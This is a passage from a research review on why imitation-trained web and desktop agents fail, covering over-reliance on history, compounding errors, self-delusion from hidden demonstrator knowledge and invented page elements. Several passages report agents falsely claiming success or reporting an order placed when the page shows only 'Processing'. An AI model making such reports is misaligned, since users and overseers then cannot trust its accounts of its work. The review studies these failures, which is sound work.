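### Too much history or too little

Some shortcuts rely on the history and others bypass it, and the two kinds cause different errors. The rule "destination typed, so click Search" relies on the history. In the recordings, a click on Search usually leads to choosing a flight, so an agent that follows the sequence will try to choose a flight even when the page shows an alert instead of results. Where the recordings contain runs of the same action, such as scrolling through a long list, the agent learns to repeat that action and may keep scrolling after it has reached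 the end.

Other rules use the page and ignore the history. For example, an agent may learn to click Search whenever the form looks complete, or Send whenever the message box holds a finished message. Such a rule fails when the page looks the same after the click, because the agent then clicks again. *History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* (2025), a paper on training agents to use their earlier steps, describes its model before that training as "history-agnostic". The agents in *See, Think, Act* (2025) instead neglect the page, flipping switches that are already in the desired position.

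Repetition alone doesn't show which shortcut an agent has learned. An explanation that can attribute errors to relying on the history either too much or too little is also hard to refute after the fact. Researchers could test it by first measuring how well the history alone and the page alone predict the recorded actions, then predicting which error the trained agent will make.

Scores on recorded steps can't show whether history will harm an agent when it acts. In *Less is More* (2025), a two-billion-parameter model tested on recorded phone tasks matched the recorded action at 62.5% of steps when it saw only the current screen, at 66.0% when it also received the last four actions, and at 69.0% when it received the last four screens as well. According to *HiconAgent* (2025), other studies of supervised training have found the same pattern. These gains are consistent with the driving studies,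 where history also improved the prediction of held-out recordings and did harm only when the cars drove.

Live runs on desktop tasks give mixed evidence for this explanation. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) measured how often three small agents exactly repeated their previous action. Two general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, did so in 32.1% and 29.8% of steps, while OpenCUA-7B, a model specialised for computer use, did so in 7.1%. If training on interface recordings taught agents to copy, we would expect the specialised model to repeat itself most. However, the comparison is imperfect because the models come from different families and some repeated steps, such as scrolling, are legitimate.

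Lee and Choi also tested histories of zero, one and four past steps. Loops and premature claims of success dominated the failures in nearly all settings, and the main effect of a longer history was to turn some failures into false claims of success. An agent with no history can't copy its last action from the record, but it can still loop because an unchanged screen gives it the same input again.

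### Removing or swapping what the agent sees

Researchers can test whether a model relies on part of its input by removing that part, or replacing it with something false, and seeing whether the model's actions change. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that robot policies kept a high success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, after losing the written instruction. The view of the scene was usually enough to trigger the trained behaviour. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test that edits an object out of the scene. The models' written reasoning stopped mentioning the object, but the planned path didn't always match the manoeuvre in the reasoning. Such tests therefore have to check the action as well as the explanation.

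Several groups ran such tests on interface agents and other tool-using agents in 2026. The tests below can reveal neglect, but they can't show that imitation training caused it, because none compares the same model before and after that training. The causal claim is still an inference from cars and robots.

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had browser agents take part in online psychology experiments and reran four of the tasks without screenshots. The agents still received the page's text and a list of its elements, but their overall scores fell by 31% to 53%, a statistically significant drop on three of the four tasks. The agents had evidently been using the screenshots, but the drop doesn't show how often they overlooked something in them, since any agent does worse without information it needs.

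The history test comes from agents that call software functions instead of clicking. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 300 histories that ended just before Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, chose its next action. They made two versions of each, one with the record of the latest completed call and its result, and one without. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. A model that copied its last action would have shown the reverse, because without the record it would have had nothing to copy.

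Even with its full history, the same model repeated a call and got the same result at least once in 29.0% of tasks. The one-step figure could account for this, since a 3.3% chance of repetition at each step gives 1 − 0.967¹² ≈ 33% over an average run of about 12 steps. The match is rough, because the 3.3% comes from shortened histories and covers only the latest call. When the program summarised older steps to save space, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that still appeared word for word in the input. The model therefore used its history most of the time, but its lapses affected a quarter or more of its runs.

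The most detailed swap test concerns the page. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a screenshot and the page's underlying structure, and made the two disagree. In one case, a control is labelled "Reservations" in the screenshot but "Budget Truck" in the edited structure, and the model has to say what the control shows. From the screenshot alone, the models answered 85% to 93% of 120 such questions correctly. When also given the structure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched to the false label on 30% of the questions it had answered correctly. The share was 51% for GPT-5.4 and 75% for InternVL3-8B. People given both inputs followed the false label 3% of the time.

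The conflict also arises without any editing. On live pages with clocks, tickers and counters, the structure can be a few seconds older than the screenshot. In a small sample of 42 examples from 11 sites, four open models followed the outdated value in 38% to 88% of cases.

The shortcut explanation would predict this. If the structure and the screenshot almost always agree in training, a model that copies from the structure has the same loss as one that checks the screenshot. The models had also read the screenshot correctly, so misreading can't be the cause. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blanking out the false label inside the model restored the correct answer in 63% of cases, against 3% for blanking out an equal amount of other text. Still, trusting the structure is sensible when nobody has said which source to believe. Telling GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative cut the rate at which it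 followed the false text from 51% to 5%. The instruction did much less for the open models when they had to click instead of answering a question, and they still followed the false text in 92% to 97% of cases.

In short browser tasks that needed at least two clicks, agents misled at the first step recovered from this kind of error at most 3% of the time, even though every later page was accurate.

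Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that training a model on page structure teaches it to trust that structure. Their example is OS-Atlas-7B, which its developers fine-tuned to act on lists of page elements. When the page structure was false, the model still followed it for 60% of the icons and other controls it recognised correctly in phone screenshots, and 98% of those in desktop screenshots. GPT-5.4-nano, a small general-purpose model, did so almost as often, for 58% and 95%.

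Two other interface agents, UGround and Aguvis, share a base model with OS-Atlas but followed false text in only 2% to 7% of cases, against 96% to 97% for OS-Atlas. This gap may not come from training, because UGround and Aguvis also click by coordinates, and the form of the action can produce a gap of that size by itself. When only that form was changed for a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it followed the false text in 11% of cases when it gave coordinates, 64% when it gave an element's code and 98% when it gave a text label.

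## Second explanation: the recordings leave out mistakes and hidden knowledge

Skipping the date field does no harm until the agent meets a form where that field is empty. Recordings rarely contain such pages, because demonstrators know what they are doing and developers usually discard failed attempts. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for having agents practise on live websites. In *OpAgent*, which describes a web agent from Ant Group, they write that agents that learn only from recordings "struggle to recover from execution failures". They state this as a premise and don't test it.

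An agent can reach an unfamiliar page because the site differs from the one in the recordings, as when the date field starts out empty. It can also get there by making a mistake, as when it clicks Search and gets an alert. The classical theory of imitation deals with the agent's own mistakes.

### How one mistake can spoil the rest of a run

Suppose an agent picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step on pages the demonstrator would also have reached. If mistakes didn't affect later pages, the agent would take εT wrong steps on average in a run of T steps. With ε = 0.02 and T = 20, that is 0.4.

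Now suppose that the first mistake takes the agent to a page unlike any in the recordings, and that it gets every later step wrong as well. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 wrong steps. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, so the expected cost is at most

ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

In the example this is 4.2 wrong steps, about ten times the estimate without knock-on effects. This is slightly too high, because the agent can make a first mistake at step t only if it has made none before. Allowing for that gives 3.7. If the task takes 40 steps instead of 20, the estimate without knock-on effects doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, while the estimate with them rises from 3.7 to 12.8.

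Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved the general result in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing at most 1, π is the agent and π* the demonstrator. Here ε is the agent's average error rate on the demonstrator's pages. The extra cost in the example can therefore be as high as 0.02 × 20² = 8. It can exceed 4.2 because only the average has to equal 0.02. An agent with a 40% chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one later has the same average. If that first mistake ruins all 20 steps, the expected cost is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

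On recorded pages, all these agents would have a step success rate of 98%, whether or not they can recover from a mistake.

The quadratic growth applies to the number of wrong steps. If all that matters is whether the task succeeds, each run counts as at most one failure, and the probability of at least one mistake is at most εT, or 0.4. With independent errors, it is 33%. If the agent never recovers from a mistake, those 33% of runs contain about 11 wrong steps each, and the rest contain none. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a similar split, in which runs tend to either go well or derail completely. It calls independent errors that compound from step to step "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

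Many mistakes on websites are easy to undo. On the booking form, a person who sees the alert types the date and clicks Search again, which takes perhaps two extra steps. Ross and colleagues show that if the demonstrator could recover from any single wrong action in at most u extra steps, the agent takes at most uTε extra steps on average. With u = 2, that is 0.8 steps instead of 8. But this bound holds only if ε is the agent's error rate on the pages it reaches itself, including the one with the alert. Easily undone mistakes therefore keep the number of extra steps low only if the agent knows what to do after a mistake, and recordings without mistakes don't teach that.

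### How a failed step affects the next one

A failed click on Search adds the same entry to the history as a successful one, so an agent that follows the recorded sequence may carry on as if the search had worked.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the influence of earlier errors with a task that has no page to misread. The researchers gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and checked whether it did the hundredth addition correctly. They judged only the latest addition, so starting from a wrong total did not count against the model.

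The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the hundredth addition was. Models with more than 200 billion parameters also did worse after a history with errors. They were almost perfect after an error-free one, so length alone didn't cause the drop. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict a likely continuation, since a text full of mistakes will probably contain more of them. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

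Removing older turns from the input also reduced the errors. That works for a running total because the model needs only the last value, but an interface agent may need the earlier turn that shows it has already clicked the plus sign beside "Adults".

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from more realistic tasks and estimated that about a third of those on WebShop, a simulated online shop, resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is loose because they included runs in which the agent misjudged its progress or followed an overlong plan after an earlier error. The effect also appeared in the addition experiment, which didn't require interface agents, so recordings of websites can't be its only source.

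### When imitation avoids the quadratic growth

The εT² theorem assumes a given error rate and does not address whether training would produce an agent with that error rate. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, a learner needs only one demonstration to imitate the expert perfectly.

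*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) examines what happens when a developer trains an agent with the logarithmic loss, which language models use. Its argument for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation has three steps.

1. Let ρ be the probability that the agent and the demonstrator choose different actions at least once in a run. Up to their first disagreement they see the same pages, so ρ is the same whichever of them is in control.
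2. If a run can cost at most R, the agent's expected extra cost is at most Rρ.
3. Adding up the logarithmic loss over a recording gives minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent would choose every action in it. Training therefore fits whole recordings, and with enough of them ρ becomes small, however long each one is.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is at most

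8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recordings and |Π| is the number of policies the model can choose from. The length T does not appear. If every wrong step costs 1, then R = T, so the bound grows in proportion to the length and not to its square.

In the earlier example, ρ is at most 0.4, so the cost is at most 20 × 0.4 = 8. Suppose the task takes 40 steps instead and the developer has the same number of recordings. Foster and colleagues' result still guarantees that ρ is at most 0.4, so the cost is at most 40 × 0.4 = 16. Ross and Bagnell's formula gives the same number, because a 40% chance of disagreement spread over 40 steps is an average error rate ε of 0.01, and 0.01 × 40² = 16. The bound grows quadratically only if ε stays fixed as the task gets longer, and here ε halves from 0.02 to 0.01.

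Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the gap between imitator and expert did not widen in longer runs. The gap did widen with length in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complicated expert.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The model must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy using the input it receives.
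- The set of possible policies must not become more complex as tasks get longer. This is plausible for a language model, which uses the same parameters at every step.
- The agent must act in the environment that produced the recordings.
- The demonstrator must be consistent. If the demonstrator's choices vary, the error shrinks more slowly, roughly with the square root of n.

The booking site breaks the third condition, because the date field was full in every recording and empty when the agent arrived.

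Much of the later theory concerns the first condition. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can grow with length again when the model can't represent the demonstrator exactly. Even if some available policy comes close to the demonstrator, training with the logarithmic loss may select one whose distance from the demonstrator increases with every additional step. The paper proves that no objective that sums a loss over the steps can fully avoid this. A different method could in principle, but it requires too much computation to be practical. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) challenges Foster and colleagues' comparison on another point. It shows that when mistakes are easy to recover from and labelling effort is counted per step, an expert who corrects the agent's own runs can teach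 it more efficiently than complete recordings can.

### Agents that start from a mistake

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether errors compound in real agents. Bu, Liu and colleagues (*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, 2026) collected about 1,500 failed runs on desktop tasks and had people identify the action that caused each failure. They removed unrelated earlier mistakes, replayed each run through that action, and let another agent take over either immediately or after one, three or five more steps of the failed run. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents then completed, and how often they noticed the error straight after taking over.

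| Agent | Takes over at once | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | Notices the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 65.4 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 40.7 | 30.3 | 23.3 | 19.0 | 46.3 |
| UI-TARS1.5-7B | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 38.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 5.9 |

The agents do sometimes recover, so the assumption that every later step goes wrong is too pessimistic. But a few more steps down the wrong path reduce their chances of recovering by 39% to 64%. Bu and colleagues suggest two causes, which the test doesn't separate: the desktop is further from the state it should be in, and the longer history of wrong steps misleads the agent.

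They also compared these failures with the mistakes in three training datasets, two of recorded tasks and one built to teach reflection. The mistakes in the datasets were mostly slips, such as a misplaced click, that are obvious on the next screen. The agents more often failed because they planned badly or misjudged how far they had got, and some of these errors became visible only several steps later. Agents therefore see some mistakes in training, but few of the kind they make themselves.

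*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether this gap matters. The researchers let Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, continue from 571 states in its own failed runs. It completed the task from two of them (0.35%). They then trained one copy of the model on successful demonstrations and another on a similar amount of text showing recoveries from errors.

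| Training | Completes ordinary tasks | Recovers from its own failures |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Successful demonstrations | 13.8% | 0.35% |
| Recoveries from errors | 24.5% | 10.33% |

More demonstrations of success made the agent better at its tasks but no better at recovering from mistakes, as the missing-mistakes explanation predicts. But part of the recovery data's advantage may come from the fact that a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Terra, wrote about a fifth of the examples.

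Most failures remained even with recovery training. The strongest models in the study also recovered from only a minority of their own failed states, 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.7% for GPT 5.5. False beliefs about being finished were particularly hard to correct. In about 145 of the study's 619 failed runs, the agent had stopped too early or used up its steps in a loop. Agents that took over straight after the error recovered from only two of these, even when a hint identified the faulty step.

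Some of these failures to recover are not operative hallucinations. Many of the original errors left a screen that looked normal. The agents also received only the 20 latest screenshots, and none recovered without help once the screenshot of the original error was no longer among them. Those failures are at least partly due to the agents' lack of access to that screenshot.

Studies that start from failed runs also make agents look worse at recovering than they usually are, because they leave out the mistakes agents corrected on the way to success. *When to Intervene?* (2026) includes those corrected mistakes. In 613 pairs of an earlier and a later error from the same run, agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors, and from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. Across 727 runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered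 from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

### The prize and the frog

Rohatgi and colleagues note that a model may be unable to represent the demonstrator because the demonstrator knew something that the model's input doesn't contain. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind had already shown in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) that this can cause a peculiar error, even with unlimited recordings. They explain it with a game.

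A prize is equally likely to be in box 1 or box 2, and the other box contains a frog. A demonstrator who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. In 100 recordings, we would expect the demonstrator to find the prize in box 1 about 50 times and in box 2 about 50 times, and no recording would show the frog.

A model learns from these recordings without being able to see where the prize is. When it has to play, it picks each box with probability ½, as the demonstrator did on average. Suppose it picks box 1. If it now updates its probabilities as it would after watching the demonstrator open that box, it gets

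P(prize in 1 | box 1 opened) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the demonstrator opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and box 2, respectively. The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although it chose box 1 at random and will find the frog half the time. It would have assigned the same probability if it had picked box 2.

The demonstrator's choice was evidence because it depended on where the prize was, and the model's choice doesn't. In the language of causal inference, the model should treat its own action as an intervention, written do(·). This replaces the demonstrator's probabilities of 1 and 0 with a probability that is the same wherever the prize is. For a random choice that is ½, so

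P(prize in 1 | do(open box 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

A model that opens a box at random learns nothing about the prize until it observes the contents. Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken certainty a self-delusion.

The second example shows how the same mistake can lead to repetition. A gambling machine has five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The demonstrator knows which lever is best but is a little careless, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model initially gives each lever a 20% chance of being the best.

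Suppose it pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The failed pull is three times as likely if lever 3 is a poor lever as it is if lever 3 is the best. But if the model also counts its own pull as evidence, the demonstrator would have been six times as likely to choose lever 3 if it was the best. The net effect is to double the odds of lever 3 against each of the others, and its probability rises to

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

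Treating the pull as an intervention lowers the probability to 7.7%. The model that makes the mistake therefore becomes more confident in a lever because it pulled it, even though the lever failed. Ortega and colleagues print three simulated runs of this kind, and in two of them the model settled on a wrong lever. In one, it pulled the same wrong lever 19 times out of 20 and won five times in total.

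### Clicking Confirm

An invented online shop shows how this could affect an interface agent. The checkout page displays a saved card but not whether the bank still accepts it, and the card no longer works for 20 customers in 100. The demonstrator knows which cards are good. She clicks Confirm if the card works and enters a new one first if it doesn't. In the recordings, every click on Confirm with the saved card leads to a completed order.

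The agent can't tell the good cards from the bad ones, so it clicks Confirm with probability 0.8. Suppose the next page says "Processing" whether or not the card is valid. The probability that the order will go through is 1 if the agent's own click is treated as evidence that the card is valid, but still 0.8 if the click is treated as an intervention. In the recordings, the demonstrator's next step was to report that the order had been placed. An agent that copies this step will make a false report after one in five clicks on Confirm, while the page still says "Processing".

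A "Card declined" page, however, never follows that click in the recordings. This is a case of missing mistakes, and what the agent does next depends on what the model has learned elsewhere about such messages. Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion should have little effect when observations reveal the hidden fact. Self-delusion therefore better explains agents that assume success after an unclear result than agents that ignore a plain error message.

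They also state a stricter limit. If nothing hidden influenced both the demonstrator's actions and what followed, conditioning on an action gives the same result as intervening, and there is no delusion. This limit applies to the second click on Search in the booking example. The empty date field and the alert are both in the model's input, so hidden knowledge can't account for the error.

When the demonstrator knows something the recordings leave out, more recordings of the same kind don't help. The model would only learn more precisely that Confirm is followed by success. Ortega and colleagues show that training can correct the problem if the demonstrator says what to do after the model's own actions, but a fixed set of recordings doesn't show what the demonstrator would do in those situations.

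Developers may also create the problem by discarding recordings of failures. Suppose a demonstrator who doesn't know whether the cards work clicks Confirm 100 times. Eighty orders go through, and the developer keeps only those recordings. In them, every click on Confirm is again followed by a successful order, even though the demonstrator had no hidden knowledge. Ortega and colleagues describe a related fault in systems that choose actions by conditioning on a desired outcome, but extending it to filtered recordings is an inference, as is the shop example. Their evidence comes from calculations and small simulations, not tests of interface agents.

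### Reasons written in hindsight

Adding reasons to a recording afterwards can put hidden knowledge into it, even if the demonstrator knew no more than the agent. Lai and colleagues wanted a stated intention for every step in AutoWebGLM's training data but considered it impractical to collect these from people as they worked, so they had GPT-4 write the intentions after seeing the whole recording. For simple one-step tasks, a program first picked an element and an operation that the page allowed, and GPT-3.5-Turbo then wrote text to go with that action.

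A writer who has already seen the completed order might explain the click on Confirm at checkout with "The saved card is valid, so I can confirm the order." The sentence is true, but nothing on the checkout page supports it. Because the training loss covers the reasoning as well as the action, the model learns to produce that sentence when it sees a saved card. When it later acts on its own, it may write the same thing about an expired card. The sentence then becomes part of its input, which makes it more likely to click Confirm and perhaps to falsely report success.

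This is an inference about what such data could teach, since Lai and colleagues did not compare reasons written in hindsight with reasons written at the time. The danger also depends on which information the writer relied on. "The form is complete, so I can search" is harmless if the completed form is in the model's input, even if the writer had already seen the flights that came next.

Newer training data contain similar hidden help. Bu and colleagues generate recoveries by giving a model advice drawn from other attempts at the same task, then train the agent on the resulting steps without the advice. Hu and colleagues similarly use hints about where the error occurred, and remove them before training so that the agent has to find the error in the history. The agent can do this if the history still shows the error, but if the relevant screenshot has dropped out, it may instead learn to report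 an error it cannot see.

Hu and colleagues' results give some indication of whether this does harm. After training, the agent noticed an existing error in 31.9% of the failed states, up from 19.8%. Every one of those states contained an error, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms. But the agent also completed far more ordinary tasks than before, and it would probably have done worse on them if it had kept finding errors that weren't there.

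## Third explanation: the fault is there before imitation training

The first two explanations attribute the errors to the recordings, but a general-purpose model can make the same kind of error on a website before anyone has trained it on recordings of websites. In that case, imitation training may only fail to remove a fault that was already in the base model, the model the developer started with.

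### A search box that is not on the page

The most detailed evidence comes from a study by Aghzal and colleagues, which found invented elements in 32.6% of the actions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 2,071 actions came from 300 tasks on live websites, with at most ten actions per task. At each step, the model received the task, a summary of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of the available actions. The prompt included an instruction in capital letters not to output any action missing from the list. The model then wrote one sentence of reasoning and an action.

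One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a used-car site. The model tried to type into a search field, but the list contained no such field. It could have clicked a link labelled "Shop". In the most common errors, as in this one, the model named a "Search", "Find" or "Explore" element that suited its plan but did not exist.

The researchers also looked at how the word "Search" forms inside the model, which processes its input in 28 layers. They used a technique called the logit lens to convert the values in each of the middle and later layers into words, as if the computation had ended at that layer. In the failed steps, the last seven layers converged on a few generic labels such as "Search" and "Enter". The Chinese word for "search" often appeared a few layers before the English one, which suggests the model was using a general concept of searching rather than copying a label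 from the page.

The action list helped to produce "Search", even though no element of that name was on it. Aghzal and colleagues took steps at which the model had written "Search" and added random noise to its internal representation of one part of the input at a time. Noise on the task description left the average probability of "Search" at 0.67. Noise on the action list cut it to 0.33, and undoing that noise in a single late layer restored up to 0.36. Perhaps a list full of shop links suggests the kind of site that usually has a search box, but the experiment doesn't show which feature of the list matters. The task description may have had little influence because the model had already put its plan into the sentence of reasoning.

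The model also usually adapted to the list. The researchers selected first steps where the model had chosen a valid action, deleted that action from the list and ran the model again. It invented an element in 38% of cases and chose something still available in the rest.

### A warning sign inside the model

If the fault lies in the model's plan, signs of it may appear before the model names an element. Aghzal and colleagues looked for them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the values in one layer. They trained it on some of the runs and tested it on others. At the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any output, the best probe had an AUC of 0.80. Given one step that will end in an invented element and one that won't, it scores the first higher 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

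The researchers take this as evidence that the model is already committed to the wrong action. A more cautious reading is that the probe detects situations in which the model tends to fail, such as a page without a search box.

To see whether the signal also influences the action, they pushed the model's internal values in the direction that the probe associates with valid actions. With x as the values in one layer, the change is

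x′ = x + αv, where v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

Here w holds the probe's weights, σ is how much each value normally varies, and α sets the strength of the push. The push worked best after the model had written its reasoning, just before it named the element. The table shows the results at that point, including those for a version of the prompt that listed the actions by number instead of in JSON.

| Strength α | Invented elements corrected, original prompt | Valid actions broken, original prompt | Invented elements corrected, numbered list | Valid actions broken, numbered list |
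|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | not reported | not reported |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% | not reported | not reported |

At the best setting, the push corrects 85% of the invented elements and breaks 7% of the valid actions. Valid actions are about twice as common, so the damage matters. Applied to every step, the push would leave an error rate of

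0.326 × 0.146 + 0.674 × 0.070 ≈ 0.095

or 9.5%, down from 32.6%. About half of the remaining errors would be new ones caused by the push. A corrected action is also only one that appears on the list. If the model switched from an invented search box to a useless link, that would still count as a correction.

The percentages could have come from only 41 failed steps in the original format and 31 in the other, so the size of the drop from 85% to 58% is uncertain. The drop still suggests that the probe had partly learned what an error looks like in one particular prompt. The early warning was also less useful for steering than for prediction. When the researchers applied the push at the end of the prompt, they corrected at most 41.5% of the invented elements and broke 10.8% of the valid actions.

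Aghzal and colleagues also tested a more specific explanation, that knowledge from training overrides what the model reads on the page. In a language model, attention heads carry information from one part of the input to another, while feed-forward layers are thought to hold much of what the model learned in training. Earlier research on questions about documents had traced some hallucinations to feed-forward layers overriding the attention heads. If the same thing happened here, strengthening the heads and weakening those layers should help. The best of about forty combinations corrected 8.9% of the invented elements but broke 2.4% of the valid actions. Knowledge from training may still compete with the page, but no small set of components appears to control the outcome.

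In half of the valid actions, the model named an element it had already used at an earlier step. Noise on the action list didn't change these choices, because the model could recover the name from its history, but it did change the choice when the list was the only source. An action can therefore be on the list even though the model didn't take it from there. Some of these repeats may have been pointless second clicks on a real button, which the 32.6% doesn't include.

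### How the form of the answer changes the error

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, suggests that how often a model invents page elements depends heavily on the format in which it must give its choice. It ran agents on 104 tasks on live websites. The three models were all small and inexpensive (GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), although the later study cites this work as evidence that even frontier models invent page elements. The earlier study compared answer formats only on GPT-5-nano.

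GPT-5-nano's actions were invalid 34% of the time when it had to write out both the action and its target, but only 2% of the time when it just had to give the number of an action on the list. The rate was 3% in a third setup with a wider range of actions, including opening a web address and searching Google.

No training took place between these setups, so a developer can remove most invented elements by changing the output format. But the mismatch between plan and page remains. According to the earlier paper, a model that picks numbers from a list tends to choose arbitrarily when nothing on the list suits its plan. With the wider range of actions, GPT-5-nano often went to Google or typed an address from memory. Of the addresses it opened, 32% led to pages that didn't exist.

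GPT-5-nano also repeated actions and ignored their results. In 34.2% of cases, a valid action changed nothing on the page, and 10.4% of failures came from repeating an action more than three times. In one run, the agent had to choose Great Escape Park from a menu on the website of the amusement-park company Six Flags. It tried to select the park, received a message that this had failed, opened the menu and tried again. It did this three times, although the history recorded every failure.

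A better plan alone would probably not have prevented such errors. Even with plans based on human annotations, GPT-5-nano completed every stage in only 38.5% of cases.

These results weaken any claim that the error occurs only when the researchers reporting it have trained the model on website recordings. They do not rule out a role for such recordings, because the companies that make these models may have included interface tasks in their own training. Even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is untrained only in the sense that Aghzal and colleagues did not train it further.

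### When the model looks in the wrong place

Agents that work from screenshots can also fail because they misjudge where an element is. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, scattered icons over a Windows wallpaper and asked two small interface models, ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B, to find one of them. The researchers knew every icon's position, so they could tell whether a wrong answer fell just outside the target, near a different icon or away from all icons. Many of the errors fell just outside the target, and few were away from all icons.

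They found a similar pattern on ScreenSpot, a test using real screenshots. ShowUI-2B hit the target in 75.9% of cases and either hit it or came within a relative distance of 0.05 in 84.5%, so more than a third of its misses were close. The model's probabilities suggest it had often recognised the right element. It writes a position as digits, and when it is confident, the probabilities form a sharp peak around one digit. The average sharpness was 0.59 for hits, 0.54 for near misses and 0.40 for other errors. Near misses are therefore mostly errors of aim and are weak evidence about whether the agent ignores the page.

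ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B are both built on Qwen2-VL, so comparing them with that model also gives a rough idea of the effect of interface training. In one comparison on ScreenSpot, the two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL found 17.7% of the targets, ShowUI-2B found 75.1%, and UGround-V1-2B found 77.7%. If these figures are right, interface training removed most of the errors.

But the low score may partly reflect how the test was given. Tao and colleagues report 22.7% for a newer base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Jin and colleagues measured 77.2% for the same model on ScreenSpot-V2, a later version of the test. The gap seems more likely to come from differences in the prompt or the expected coordinate format than from differences in difficulty. Training on interfaces probably improves how accurately a model locates items on the screen, but by less than these scores imply.

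Cases where the element is missing altogether are closer to the invented search box. *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which covers a system that turns video tutorials into training recordings, describes models that give coordinates for absent elements based on the usual screen layout. For example, they may assume there is a close button near the top right corner. If developers use such a model to label recordings, its mistakes become part of the demonstrations. The T2T system therefore checks that an element is present, and deletes a click from the recording if it can't find the target.

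*VenusBench-GD* (2025), a benchmark for locating screen elements, similarly reports that models tend to comply with instructions that are impossible or contradict the screen. In a subtler error described in *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a model asked to click the "First Name" text box clicked the words "First Name" above it.

None of this shows where the habit comes from. Developers train many of these models specifically to locate elements. If every training example contains its target, the model never practices answering that something isn't there, and that gap in the data could explain the habit just as well as a fault in the base model could.

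### Does imitation raise or lower the error?

Training a model on recordings should make the error more common if imitation causes it, as Lai and colleagues believed. If the base model already has the fault, good recordings should reduce it or leave it unchanged.

Jin and colleagues tested this in HalluClear with 9,000 examples from public datasets, using 3,000 for imitation and 6,000 for reinforcement learning. In a third of the examples, the model had to find an element on a web page or desktop. The rest were steps from phone tasks. Half of these steps came with an instruction for the current step, and half came with only the overall goal.

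A larger model, Qwen3-VL-MAX, wrote the reasoning for the examples in a format adapted from a military decision-making scheme, observe-orient-decide-act:

1. Observe: describe the layout, the state of the screen and its main elements.
2. Orient: relate these to the task, the history and any instruction for the current step.
3. Decide: choose an action and the part of the screen it concerns.
4. Act: output the action, check it against the reasoning and summarise the step.

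After the imitation stage, the model practised on further examples and received a reward for each answer:

R = 1[all sections present] + 1[observe, orient, decide in order] + 1[right type of action] × (1 + w · 1[right details])

Each 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 1 for actions such as clicks, which need a location, and 0.5 for actions such as typing. If the recorded action is a click on the date field, a well-formatted answer scores 4 if it clicks the date field, 3 if it clicks Search, and 2 if it types something.

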